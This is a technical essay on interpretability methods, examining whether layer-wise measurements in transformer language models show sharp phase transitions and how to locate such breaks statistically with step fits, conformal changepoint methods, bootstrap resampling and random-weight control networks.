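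If the first token's vector in a 100-token prompt has norm 1,000 and the other 99 have norm 10, then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 9,900. The top direction therefore has at least 99% of the variance, whichever way the other 99 vectors point. (Strictly, this is a share of the summed squares, since the mean has not been subtracted.) Subtracting the mean first barely lowers the share, which is still about 99% if the other 99 vectors point in unrelated directions.

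One very large vector also forces the entropy down. If all 100 vectors had norm 10 and were orthogonal, the entropy would be at its maximum, $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. If the first vector's norm then grew to 1,000, the entropy could be at most about 0.10. A layer that enlarged only this vector and left the other 99 unchanged would therefore appear to compress the whole representation sharply.

The entropy also makes the norm's growth look more sudden than it is. In the same example, the first token's share of the total rises from 10% to 90% as its norm grows from about 33 to about 300. A norm that doubled at every layer would cover that range in just over three layers, but it would take between six and seven to grow from 10 to 1,000.

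### How far the sink rate is separate

The theorem doesn't cover attention, so the sink rate could in principle have disagreed with the other two measurements. To test the connection, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the MLP adds to the first token at layer 0 of Llama 3 8B, where that model's massive activation starts. The first token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the sink rate, previously 0.85 to 1.0, fell to zero. So in this model, all three curves depend on one MLP's output at one position.

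The link is weaker elsewhere. The researchers mention cases in which sinks persisted after the compression had disappeared. As they lowered the cap on the massive activation in Pythia 410M, the sinks generally weakened, but less predictably than the entropy rose. In GPT OSS, the sink rate rises and falls from layer to layer, perhaps because every other layer attends only to nearby tokens and often can't attend to the first one.

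Other work also separates massive activations from attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, conclude that they occur together largely because modern transformers place normalisation before each attention and MLP block. When that arrangement was removed, they no longer occurred together. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared the layers at which each makes its largest jump. The massive activation jumped two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama.

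I would therefore count the entropy and the norm as almost one measurement, and the sink rate as adding only a little to it. The entropy and the norm can still disagree, because the theorem depends on the ratio of $M$ to $R$. In Gemma 7B, all the norms start high, and the ratio rises because the other tokens' norms shrink. Someone who looked only for a spike in the first token's norm would miss the rise.

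However, the shared cause does switch on abruptly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge within one layer, not gradually over many, and that their direction is stable afterwards. In Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place the onset at layer 5 whatever the input. But to eliminate the compression in that model, they had to ablate the MLP's contribution to the first token at layers 0, 5, 6 and 7, so the cause is still somewhat spread across layers.

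The fixed onset is weaker evidence than it seems. In a decoder-only model, the first position can attend only to itself. If every prompt begins with the same marker, then at each layer the first token's vector is the same for every prompt, so its norm must jump at the same layer however many prompts are tested. The fixed layer also doesn't show that the architecture alone determines where the jump happens, since all three effects appeared in the Pythia models at around step 1,000 of training.

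### Whether a massive activation begins a new stage

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that the massive activation turns off mixing between tokens. In their Mix-Compress-Refine account, the early layers spread attention broadly, so each token gathers information from many others. Then the massive activation appears, and many heads start attending to the first token. The vector they copy from it is close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the residual stream. In roughly the last 15% of layers, the norms of the other tokens catch up with the first token's, and heads switch to sharp patterns such as attending to the previous or current token.

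This argument is stronger than one based only on a jump in entropy, because it includes a mechanism by which the onset could change what the layers do. If most heads stop moving information between tokens, the processing has changed. The average spread of attention also falls steeply after the first few layers, from 0.7 or more to between 0.3 and 0.4.

But low spread doesn't show that mixing has stopped. A head that always copies from the previous token also has low spread, yet it moves information at every position. The researchers acknowledge that their score can't distinguish such heads from sinks.

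A more serious problem is that the models' answers improve much later than the onset. With the logit lens, the larger models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions was mostly flat until 40% to 60% of depth and then rose sharply. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the MLPs need time to process the compressed signal. They don't call the rise a separate phase because no massive activation appears or fades there. But this defines phases by massive activations, so the agreement between massive activations and phase boundaries follows from the definition and is no longer a finding. A researcher who started from accuracy would have put the boundary near the middle of the model.

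Linear probes on the same questions did best at 25% to 75% of depth. This roughly fits the middle phase but doesn't tie its start to a particular layer. The mixing phase also varies in length, from a single layer in some models to about a fifth of the depth in others. The last phase has no abrupt start, since the other tokens' norms begin to rise at 40% to 60% of depth.

Researchers still disagree about whether models need massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes two camps. One sees them as a by-product of the architecture, and points out that changes such as gating the attention can shrink them with little or no harm to language modelling. The other thinks they have a function, such as regulating training. The paper's own experiment gave a model a separate channel that should have made massive activations unnecessary in the vectors it decodes,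 but they appeared anyway. If a model can predict text about as well without massive activations, their onset can't be what starts a necessary stage, although the stage might still exist and start in some other way.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the massive activation to explain the entropy, the sinks and the norm. This ablation shows why the three curves agree, but not whether the change they share is a change of stage. It could have helped to decide that if they had also checked whether the middle layers still mixed information between tokens and still did the work attributed to them.

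### A case with more varied measurements

Cheng and colleagues also found several measures changing together, but their measures have less in common with each other. They studied OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, using 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections. At each layer they kept only the last token's vector, so a huge vector at the first position can't enter their calculations directly, though later tokens still attend to it.

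They started from the broad peak in intrinsic dimension across the middle layers. They estimated the dimension from how distances grow as more neighbours are counted. In $d$ dimensions, doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the radius that holds them by about $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. They then compared the peak with three other kinds of result.

The first was probing, which used small neural networks to predict facts about each sentence from its vector. Their accuracy on sentence length began to fall sharply at the start of the peak or just before it. Their accuracy at detecting swapped words, reversed clauses, or an out-of-place noun or verb reached or nearly reached its plateau within the peak. In the transfer tests, the performance of linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and comment toxicity also levelled off there.

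For the comparison between models, Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. For each of $N$ texts, they found its nearest neighbour in one model's layer, $A$, and looked up that neighbour's rank by distance, $r^B$, in another model's layer, $B$:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i,j \,:\, r^A_{ij} = 1} r^B_{ij}$$

A value near 0 means neighbours in $A$ are also neighbours in $B$, and a value near 1 means neighbours in $A$ don't help predict neighbours in $B$. Low values clustered where the two models' peaks overlapped, although some also occurred elsewhere.

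Several controls test whether the results are artefacts. When the words in the text collections were shuffled, intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer, so the peak depends on meaningful text. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, which makes it unlikely that the original probes were just memorising. Halving or doubling the number of neighbours barely changed the dimension estimates. The peak also grew during Pythia's training, which is relevant to whether an untrained network would have one, but the earliest checkpoint listed is step 512.

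I would count these four kinds of result as two families of evidence, because they are not all independent of each other. Intrinsic dimension and information imbalance both use Euclidean distances between neighbours, so a few very large dimensions could distort both. Probing and transfer both train classifiers on the last token's vector. Two families are still better evidence than three quantities that one token controls.

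The agreement is also loose, because the usual peak, from layer 7 to layer 20, covers 44% of a 32-layer model, and a plateau placed at random would fall inside it nearly half the time. OPT is more informative because its peak is later and about half as long, and its probe accuracies also changed later. A rival explanation in which these changes always come at a fixed depth would not predict that.

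Cheng and colleagues also report that next-token prediction was better when the peak came earlier. Across fifteen combinations of model and text collection, the rank correlation between the peak's onset and the average prediction error was 0.65. But each model's peak started at nearly the same layer in all three collections, so the sample is closer to five independent cases, one per model, than to fifteen.

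They conclude that language models undergo a phase transition instead of refining their representations gradually. The results support a broad region in which several properties change, which is a weaker claim than a sharp boundary. The researchers did not run a causal test, and they themselves call for layer ablations.

Comparing these results with the first-token study also shows that a measure's result depends heavily on which vectors go into it. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B, which both studies include, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found extreme compression, while Cheng and colleagues found that dimensionality was at its highest. The findings are compatible because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the vectors of all the tokens in a single prompt, including the huge first one, while Cheng and colleagues measured the last-token vectors of thousands of different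 texts.

### Finding the layer with one tool and testing it with another

Researchers can use one measurement to fix the layer of the boundary before looking at the others. This keeps them from choosing the layer where the curves agree best, which is tempting when they look at several curves at once.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, come close to this design. They trained tuned lenses on eight models and found, for each layer, the directions that the lens corrected most strongly. The similarity of those directions between neighbouring layers rose, levelled off and then fell, and they placed one boundary where it levelled off and another where it began to fall. They then took other measurements on held-out text. The effective rank of the vectors, roughly the number of directions in substantial use, peaked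 near the first boundary in most of the models, which gives that boundary some support. But the lens's accuracy at identifying the model's final prediction improved smoothly through both boundaries in all eight. Because accuracy was measured with the same lenses used to find the boundaries, it should, if anything, have been biased towards agreeing with them.

A second tool can share the first tool's assumptions even when it is run on fresh text. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, asked where a token's vector stops resembling the input token and starts resembling the next one. In Gemma-2-2B, they first counted how often the input token and the next token were each among the five tokens closest to the vector. They then used continuous similarity scores, which also put the shift at around layer 17. The scores were a good second measure because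 this agreement counts against the top-five cut-off having created the shift. But both measures compare the vector with the same token embeddings, so they can't rule out a change of format as the explanation. Lys and colleagues also say that no sharply defined layer exists and that different tokens may shift at different depths.

The table gives some common groupings, with a variant that could reveal the error they share.

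| Tools that agree | Error they could share | Variant that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, share of the top direction, first-token norm | One huge vector determines all three | Leave that token out |
| Intrinsic dimension, information imbalance | A few large dimensions dominate the distances | Remove those dimensions |
| Nearest-token decoding, similarity to embeddings | The vectors change format | Fit a separate reader at each layer |
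| Several probes on one token | Information arrives at that token | Probe other positions |

A workable procedure is as follows.

1. List the rival explanations that are still standing, and pick a second tool for which at least one of them predicts a different result.
2. Locate the boundary with the first tool on one set of prompts. Write down the layer, the tolerance, and what the second tool should show.
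3. Apply the second tool to fresh prompts, without moving the layer. Report how much of its total change falls within the two-layer window. A sharp boundary should put at least 80% there, while an even ramp over 32 layers would put about 6%.
4. Repeat both measurements without the first token, and again with every vector scaled to length one.
5. Exchange the two tools and run the test in the other direction.

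The two checks in step 4 remove different things. In the worked example, scaling every vector to length one cuts the first token's share of the total from 99% to 1%. Scaling doesn't help if all the tokens have the same few enormous entries, because the scaled vectors still point in nearly the same direction, so the researcher should then remove those dimensions as well. Massive activations can also occur on punctuation and other special tokens, so it is worth excluding any position with an extreme norm and reporting how many were excluded.

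Even if you leave the first token out of the calculation, later tokens in the model still attend to it. If the break disappears from the entropy but remains in the attention patterns, the first token may still be affecting how the others exchange information. If it disappears from both, the original curves mainly reflected changes in one vector. Belrose and colleagues saw a smooth change in Pythia 12B after they removed two dimensions, which suggests that much of the apparent break in the Pythia family would disappear in step 4.

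## Estimating where a curve breaks and how uncertain the location is

Whichever tool a researcher uses to locate a boundary, the result is a table with one value for each prompt, training seed and layer. Taking one trained model and averaging over its prompts leaves a single curve. Here is an invented one for a 12-layer model:

0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.15, 0.14, 0.18, 0.62, 0.70, 0.69, 0.73, 0.72, 0.75

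Values measured at each layer, such as a probe's accuracy or the effect of a patch, might seem to jump after layer 6. Seeing the jump is easier than working out whether the same analysis would also have shown one if the change had been gradual.

### Fitting a step and its rivals

A step has a location and two levels. For a step after layer $k$, the best-fitting levels are the averages on each side, and the squared error is

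$$E(k) = \sum_{l \le k} (y_l - \bar{y}_{\text{left}})^2 + \sum_{l > k} (y_l - \bar{y}_{\text{right}})^2$$

Least squares fits a step at each of the 11 possible locations and chooses the one with the smallest squared error. In the example, a step after layer 6 has levels of 0.13 and 0.70 and an error of about 0.015. Moving the step one layer earlier raises the error to 0.245, and moving it one layer later raises it to 0.210. The best straight line has an error of 0.160, about eleven times that of the step after layer 6.

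A good step fit is weak evidence of a sharp boundary by itself, because a step also fits a straight ramp well. If the twelve values were 1 to 12, their squared deviations from the mean would add up to 143. The best step, after layer 6, would leave a squared error of 35, so it would explain 76% of the variance of a curve that has no jump. For a ramp over $n$ layers, with $n$ even, the best step explains a fraction $3n^2/(4(n^2-1))$ of the variance, which falls towards 75% as $n$ grows.

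The step in the example explains 98.5% of the variance, compared with 76% for a straight line. But beating a straight line is weak evidence for a step, since few depth curves rise evenly from the first layer to the last. Two better comparisons are a ramp with flat stretches before and after it, and the sigmoid from the discussion of width.

| Curve | Free parameters | Squared error | 10–90% width in layers |
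|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.160 | 8.8 |
| Step | 3 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Ramp with two corners | 4 | 0.004 | 1.1 |
| Sigmoid | 4 | 0.004 | 1.1 |

The ramp and the sigmoid can both fit the values at layers 6 and 7 exactly, because those two values determine each curve's location and width. The only remaining error is the scatter on the two plateaus, which can't show which shape is right. The choice hardly matters here, because both give a width of about one layer.

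The step is a limiting case of the other two curves, so both always fit the same data at least as well as the step does. To compare the three fairly, the researcher fits each curve to the average over half the prompts, measures its error on the average over the other half, then swaps the halves and repeats with new splits. If a ramp ten layers wide has the lowest held-out error, the step's location marks only the middle of a gradual change.

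Held-out prompts guard against fitting noise from the choice of prompts, but not against peculiarities of the model. If this model's curve dips slightly at layer 9 on every prompt, the dip will also appear in the held-out half. With thousands of prompts, a flexible curve can reliably fit better by a trivial amount, so the fitted width is more informative than which curve fits best.

### Whether, where and how abruptly

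Detection means deciding whether a curve changes, localisation means estimating where, and width describes how abrupt the change is. The statistical literature on changepoints treats the first two as separate problems. *Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) describes detection as testing the hypothesis that there is no changepoint, and localisation as testing each candidate index. *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) combines the two by including "no change" among the possible answers, so its confidence set can show that the data are insufficient to tell whether a change occurred.

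Both methods assume that the data follow one distribution up to some index and another from the next index on. Because they assume an abrupt change, they don't estimate the width of the transition, and a narrow confidence set can't be evidence that the change is abrupt.

A test for a break needs to correct for the number of locations searched. If a researcher tests each of the 11 locations in a 12-layer model at the 5% level and reports the strongest result, noise alone can produce a false detection up to 43% of the time. With the 31 locations in a 32-layer model, the figure is up to 80%. The actual rates are lower because neighbouring locations share most of their data. Dividing the 5% by the number of locations keeps the overall false-detection rate at or below 5%, but is often too strict.

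A better correction repeats the whole search on reference data. For example, the researcher can shuffle the twelve values many times, find the best step in each shuffled series, and count how often it fits at least as well as the best step in the original series. This happens only when the six low values all come first or all come last, which has a probability of 2 in 924, or 0.2%.

But the straight ramp from 1 to 12 also has a p-value of 0.2%, because a reordering matches its best step only when the values 1 to 6 all come first or all come last. The test detects that the order of the values matters, which is true of both a jump and a slope.

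It is therefore more useful to compare the step with gradual change. The researcher can fit a ramp at least, say, five layers wide and simulate new curves by adding the deviations of randomly drawn prompts to it. The researcher then repeats the search on each simulated curve and measures how much better a step fits than such a ramp. If the real curve has a step, this difference in fit should be larger for it than for almost all the simulated curves. The number of simulations limits the conclusion. Even if none of 99 simulations matches the real result, the true rate of matches could be as high as 3.7%, the upper limit that *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) gives for a null test of its own.

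The estimated location can also depend heavily on the method. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) looked for changepoints across training checkpoints, not layers, but the statistics are the same. The paper tracked how strongly a small OPT model preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones over 30,800 training steps. In nine of the 67 grammatical categories, the correct preference emerged late. One method put the change in those categories at step 20,367 on average, and another put it at step 6,994.

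Part of the explanation may be how the first method weighs the evidence. It chooses the split with the largest difference between the average after it and the average before it. Least squares instead maximises

$$\frac{k(n-k)}{n}\,(\bar{y}_{\text{right}} - \bar{y}_{\text{left}})^2$$

where $n$ is the number of values. The first factor is largest in the middle and small near the ends, where an average rests on only a few values. On a straight ramp, the difference between the two averages is the same wherever the split falls. The first method would then let noise decide the location, while least squares would choose the middle. Two methods that disagree this much suggest that the curve has no clear step.

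### How conformal localisation works

Some methods give a set of locations with a guaranteed chance of including the true one. Hore and Ramdas's method, CONCH, is conformal, meaning it gets this guarantee by comparing a score for the real data with scores for reordered versions. It assumes that the values on each side of the change are exchangeable (any order is equally likely) and that the two sides are independent. It makes no other assumption about their distributions.

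1. Choose a candidate location $t$ and suppose that it is the true changepoint.
2. Compute a score $S_t$ that is high when a change at $t$ is plausible.
3. Shuffle the values before the change among themselves and those after it among themselves, never moving a value across $t$. Recompute the score each time.
4. Let the p-value $p_t$ be the share of shuffles that score no higher than the original. If $t$ is correct, the original order is nothing special, so a very low score is unlikely.
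5. Repeat for every location, and keep those with $p_t$ above 0.05. The resulting set includes the true changepoint at least 95% of the time.

For the 12-layer curve, let the score of a location $t$ be the error of the best step anywhere minus the error of a step at $t$. The score is zero if no location fits better than $t$ and negative otherwise. Suppose the candidate is layer 8. The first eight values are six low ones followed by two high ones. If the change really came after layer 8, the two high values would be equally likely to be in any of the 28 possible pairs of positions. A step after layer 6 fits as well as it does here for only one of those pairs, so the p-value is 1/28.

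| Change after layer | p-value | Kept at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.036 | No |
| 5 | 0.143 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.143 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.036 | No |

All other locations have even lower p-values, so the 95% confidence set is layers 5, 6 and 7. Layers 5 and 7 are included because each has only one misplaced value, which could be in any of seven positions. With this score, ruling out a layer next to a clean jump requires at least 20 values on the side that contains the misplaced value.

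The method does well on longer series. Hore and Ramdas simulated 1,000 values whose average changed after the 400th. A simple score gave a set from 385 to 408, and scores based on likelihood ratios gave 397, 398 and 400. In a series of film reviews that switched from all positive to all negative after the 400th, the set was 400 and 401. When the share of positive reviews only fell from 60% to 40%, the set ran from 326 to 463, because that change is much harder to locate.

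### Why the guarantee fails for layers

The order of layers carries information because neighbouring residual-stream states share most of their content, whereas the reviews were independent of one another and their order on each side of the change carried none. Shuffling the layers produces sequences that no transformer would generate, so the p-value no longer has its intended meaning.

For the ramp from 1 to 12, every p-value is the same as in the table, so CONCH again returns layers 5, 6 and 7 as a 95% confidence set, even though the ramp has no changepoint. The calculation is correct, but the assumption behind it is false because the ramp's values are in strict order on both sides of every candidate.

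Accumulated noise alone can also look like a break. Suppose each layer adds an independent random amount, averaging zero, to a measure. The measure then drifts, so neighbouring layers have similar values. Over 12 layers, fitting a step fixed in the middle removes 51% of the expected squared variation. It would remove only 9% if the values at each layer were independent. Searching for the best location raises both figures.

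If the drift comes from the model's weights, it is the same for every prompt, so averaging over more prompts only makes the accidental break easier to see. Retraining the model with a different seed would produce different accidental breaks, which is why resampling over training seeds also matters.

Hore and Ramdas extend their method to dependent data in an appendix. They point out that if values can depend on each other in any way, it isn't clear how to define a changepoint. Their extension requires the values on each side of the changepoint to be stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour stays the same throughout, and values more than $m$ positions apart to be independent. It keeps only every $(m+1)$th value on each side of the candidate. With $m = 4$ and a candidate in the middle of a 32-layer model, that leaves eight values. The independence assumption would probably still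 fail, because what an early layer writes can persist to the end of the network.

A conformal interval around a fitted step could be narrow because the curve changes gradually everywhere. *Changepoint localization via nested exchangeability tests* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) describes a method for computing such an interval, called CLONE. It starts with a wide window around the estimated step, tests whether the values inside are exchangeable, and shrinks the window as long as the test rejects this. Values on a steady slope are not exchangeable in any window, so the test tends to keep rejecting until the window is narrow and contains too few values to reject.

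Another option is to analyse the differences between neighbouring layers, which removes simple drift. But a jump then becomes one unusually large difference instead of a lasting shift, so a changepoint method no longer suits the data. The size of the differences may also vary with depth for other reasons.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values*, prove that the error in their changepoint estimate becomes small relative to the changepoint's position as the series grows. This guarantee doesn't help with a depth curve, because a 32-layer model has only 32 points on its curve, however many prompts a researcher collects.

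### Resampling whole prompts

Prompts are a better unit for resampling because a researcher can draw them independently. The bootstrap simulates drawing new prompts by sampling with replacement from those already collected. It keeps each prompt's curve whole, so it needs no assumption about how the layers depend on each other.

1. Group the prompts by template, or by source text if they have no template.
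2. Draw as many groups as there are in the data, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the curves in the drawn groups, and fit the step, ramp and sigmoid again from scratch.
4. Compare the fits on the groups that were not drawn, usually a little over a third of them.
5. Repeat about 2,000 times. Report the smallest set of layers that includes at least 95% of the fitted locations, and the range that covers the middle 95% of the fitted widths.

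Grouping matters because prompts from the same template tend to behave alike. Suppose a study uses 10 templates with 20 prompts each, and the fitted locations for two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for correlated tools then gives an effective sample size of $200/(1 + 19 \times 0.5)$, or about 19 independent prompts. Resampling the 200 prompts individually would make the interval about a third as wide as it should be. Ten templates is also a small number to resample, so adding templates helps more than adding prompts to each.

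Step 3 has to include every choice that the researcher made using the data. If the researcher trained a probe, picked a direction or discarded some layers after looking at the curve, they should redo that step on each resample. Otherwise, the interval leaves out the uncertainty from that choice.

The result might be reported as "layers 14 and 15, with a width of 1.1 to 1.8 layers". The upper end of the width interval matters most for a claim of sharpness. If it is 6 layers, the data are compatible with a gradual change, even if every resample gives the same location. The lower end is less informative, because measurements taken once per layer can't distinguish a change that takes half a layer from one that takes a whole layer.

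Hore and Ramdas note that bootstrap intervals for changepoints generally have no exact coverage guarantee in finite samples. A bootstrap interval also describes only the variation that the researcher resampled. For example, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* bases its intervals on matched clusters with the selected attention heads held fixed, and it claims no inference across independently pretrained models.

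The analysis above uses the average curve, which can hide sharp jumps on individual prompts, so fitting each prompt separately is also useful. If the prompts are exchangeable, the range of locations across 39 of them will include the location for a 40th at least 95% of the time, because the new prompt is no more likely than any other to have the lowest or highest location. Unlike the bootstrap set, which describes uncertainty about the average, this range describes variation between prompts.

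Researchers sometimes align each prompt's curve at its own jump before averaging, to see how abrupt a typical jump is. This can mislead when the curves are noisy, because averaging pure noise aligned at each curve's largest increase also produces a sharp jump. It is safer to find the jump's location using one paraphrase of a prompt and measure its width on another.

### A rule that always finds transitions

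In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-Math models solve school maths problems. They calculated the average length of the residual-stream vectors at each layer and how much that average changed from one layer to the next. They described all layers whose change was at or above the 75th percentile as "computational phase transitions".

This rule always marks about a quarter of the layers, whatever the model does. The models have 28 layers and therefore 27 changes between layers, seven of which are at or above the threshold. The reported count is exactly 7.00 transitions in both the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, and with or without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. An untrained network of the same depth would also have seven, barring ties.

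The number of transitions is always seven, so asking for step-by-step reasoning could not have changed it. Sahoo and colleagues nonetheless cite the equal counts as part of their evidence that the resulting gain in accuracy, from 58.5% to 68.5%, didn't come from deeper computation. They also score how well the number of transitions matches the number of reasoning steps a problem should need. Because the number of transitions is fixed, that score depends only on the number of reasoning steps.

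All seven marked layers were among layers 20 to 28, where the vectors grew fastest. But when Sahoo and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time, accuracy fell most when the noise was in layers 6 to 9 and 13. They suggest that the middle layers do the critical reasoning and the late ones amplify it. A simpler explanation is that growth in vector length is a poor guide to where the important processing happens.

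A threshold can count transitions only if it allows a count of zero. The researcher could set the threshold in advance from a network known to lack a boundary, or require one layer to account for a stated share of the total change.

### A stable zone that is 13 layers long

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how stable their estimate of where the break occurs was. They studied false answers from Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. At each layer, they used a sparse autoencoder to re-express the model's state as a small number of active features from a very large set. They defined an answer's energy as its squared distance from the average true answer in this feature space, then subtracted the average energy of true answers from that of false ones.

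Chen and colleagues' transition zone begins at the first layer from which this gap grows for three layers in a row, and ends at the later layer where the gap is largest. In Gemma, the zone ran from layer 23 to layer 35, and the gap grew 20.7-fold, from 5,862 to 121,245. They describe this as an abrupt move from a stable state to a persistent high-energy one.

The rule would find a zone in most curves. Even if the gap were equally likely to rise or fall at each layer, a 42-layer model would have a 96% chance of three rises in a row somewhere. The 20.7-fold increase could also be gradual. Steady growth of 29% per layer over those 12 steps would produce it, with a 10–90% width of about seven layers.

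To test the zone's stability, they ran the procedure on 1,000 resamples, each with 1,440 draws from the 1,800 answers. Layers 23 to 35 each fell inside the zone in at least 99.8% of the resamples. This is good evidence that the location is repeatable on similar answers from this model, but not that the change is sharp, because a slow, even rise between the same two layers would be just as repeatable.

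The results also show why it is better to report a set of layers than an average. Chen and colleagues report that the zone ended at layer 36.3, plus or minus 1.9. But layers 36 to 39 were included together in 319 resamples, and layer 40 in none. These figures are consistent with the zone ending at layer 35 in about 68% of resamples and at layer 39 in the other 32%. If so, it almost never ended near the reported average, and "layer 35 or 39" would have been more accurate.

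They also report a large and highly significant difference between the layers in the zone and those before it. This adds little, because they defined the zone as the place where the gap rises. A detector of false answers provides better evidence. Using 100 features from layers 23 to 35, it scored 0.93 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.88 for the last 13 layers and 0.83 for 13 random ones. On a second dataset, the lead over the last 13 layers shrank to 0.80 against 0.78. The zone therefore seems useful for detecting false answers, but it could be useful without having sharp edges.

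### How little 16 pairs of prompts can settle

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) shows how uncertain a measurement from few prompts can be. Messenger used 16 pairs of contrasting prompts for each of three concepts in 14 models. For each of the 42 combinations of concept and model, Messenger searched the layers between 40% and 80% of depth for the one where the two groups of prompts were furthest apart, measured in standard deviations. Messenger then resampled the pairs 1,000 times.

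The median 95% interval was 3.36 standard deviations wide, and 26 of the 42 intervals contained 3.5, the study's threshold for a clear separation. If the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, narrowing the median interval to one standard deviation would take about 180 pairs.

Such uncertainty can easily hide the shape of a depth curve. In one fine-tuned Llama model, the separation stayed between 4.01 and 5.45 from 20% to 90% of depth, a range less than half as wide as the median interval. The peak's location may still be identifiable, because the same pairs were used at every layer and some of their noise may be shared. Computing the difference between two layers within each resample, or recording which layer has the largest separation, would test this.

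Searching for the largest value also biases the result. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the original estimate for one concept was 8.37, which is above its entire interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger attributes this to choosing the direction that best separates the particular pairs in the sample and recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead.

That explanation can't cover every case. Two models without instruction training had estimates of 0.69 and 0.48, below their intervals of 0.76 to 2.70 and 0.52 to 1.63. Resampling may have inflated these small separations. A resample of 16 pairs includes only about ten different ones on average, and the repeats can make each group look more compact than it is. When an estimate falls above or below its interval, the remedy is to choose the layer and direction on one set of prompts and measure the separation on another.

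## Control tests on untrained, scrambled and purpose-built networks

Resampling prompts shows whether a fitted boundary is stable, but not whether the same analysis would find one in any network. Sahoo and colleagues' rule marks seven layers as transitions in any model, so its results would look perfectly stable. To detect this problem, a researcher can run the whole analysis, from recording the states to fitting the width, on a control network that cannot have the claimed boundary. If the control shows a similar jump, the original jump is not evidence for the claim.

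### The dead-salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses in the salmon's brain because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

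The paper's demonstration uses BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, with random weights throughout. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through it, averaged the token vectors at each layer, and checked whether the main directions of variation correlated with sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, but the researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests and don't expect these correlations to survive a correction. A probe trained on the same vectors also scored above chance, which is harder to dismiss. Even random embeddings give each word its own vector, so a probe can pick up sentiment from the words without the network having learned anything.

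The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail. Each has a counterpart in boundary claims:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the seed, the data or the settings, or the researcher searched 31 locations and corrected for one.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when a researcher fits a step to a ramp.
- **Non-identifiability.** Incompatible explanations fit equally well. A smooth average curve, for example, fits both a gradual change on every prompt and sharp changes at different layers.
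- **Mismatch between measure and claim.** A probe's accuracy jumps, and the researcher reports a change in what the model does.

Ordinary statistical methods deal with estimation error, and control networks deal with much of the mismatch problem. The paper treats non-identifiability as the more fundamental problem because more data of the same kind won't remove it.

Its proposed test starts with a statistic $T$ that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher computes $T$ for the trained network, then repeats the entire analysis on $B$ randomised networks. The p-value is

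$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

where the count is the number of randomised networks that do at least as well as the trained one. With 20 of them the p-value can't fall below 0.048, and with 100 it can't fall below 0.0099.

The researchers applied this to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. For sentiment in BERT, every trained layer did much better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks. The gap did grow in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the randomised networks. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. For this task, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing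 them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

The last result shows that a control network's depth curve need not be flat. Researchers should therefore compare the trained network's curve with the control's at each layer, not with a constant chance level.

It would also be a mistake to use the parts-of-speech result to place a boundary at the first layer that beats the control, because accuracy could climb evenly across layers and merely cross the significance threshold there. Testing each layer separately also requires many control networks. For 12 layers, dividing the 5% level by the number of tests gives a threshold of 0.0042, which no layer can reach with fewer than 239 randomised networks.

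For a boundary claim, it is simpler to let $T$ be the largest change between any two neighbouring layers, and to search all locations again in each control network. This gives one number per network, so 20 controls are enough for a test at the 5% level. The change should be in the measure's own units, because rescaling can make a trivial change look like a sharp boundary. For example, if a probe's accuracy in an untrained network rises from 0.50 to 0.51 in one layer and then stays there, the rescaled curve is a perfect step.

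### What each control rules out

Besides random weights, *Dead Salmons* lists re-initialised blocks, partly trained checkpoints, shuffled labels and permuted inputs as possible controls. It notes that several of these need no more than one extra pass through the model.

| Control | Question it answers | Result that would count against a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Does the architecture alone produce the jump? | Untrained networks show a jump of similar size and width at a similar depth |
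| One re-initialised block | Does the jump depend on what that layer learned? | The jump stays where it was |
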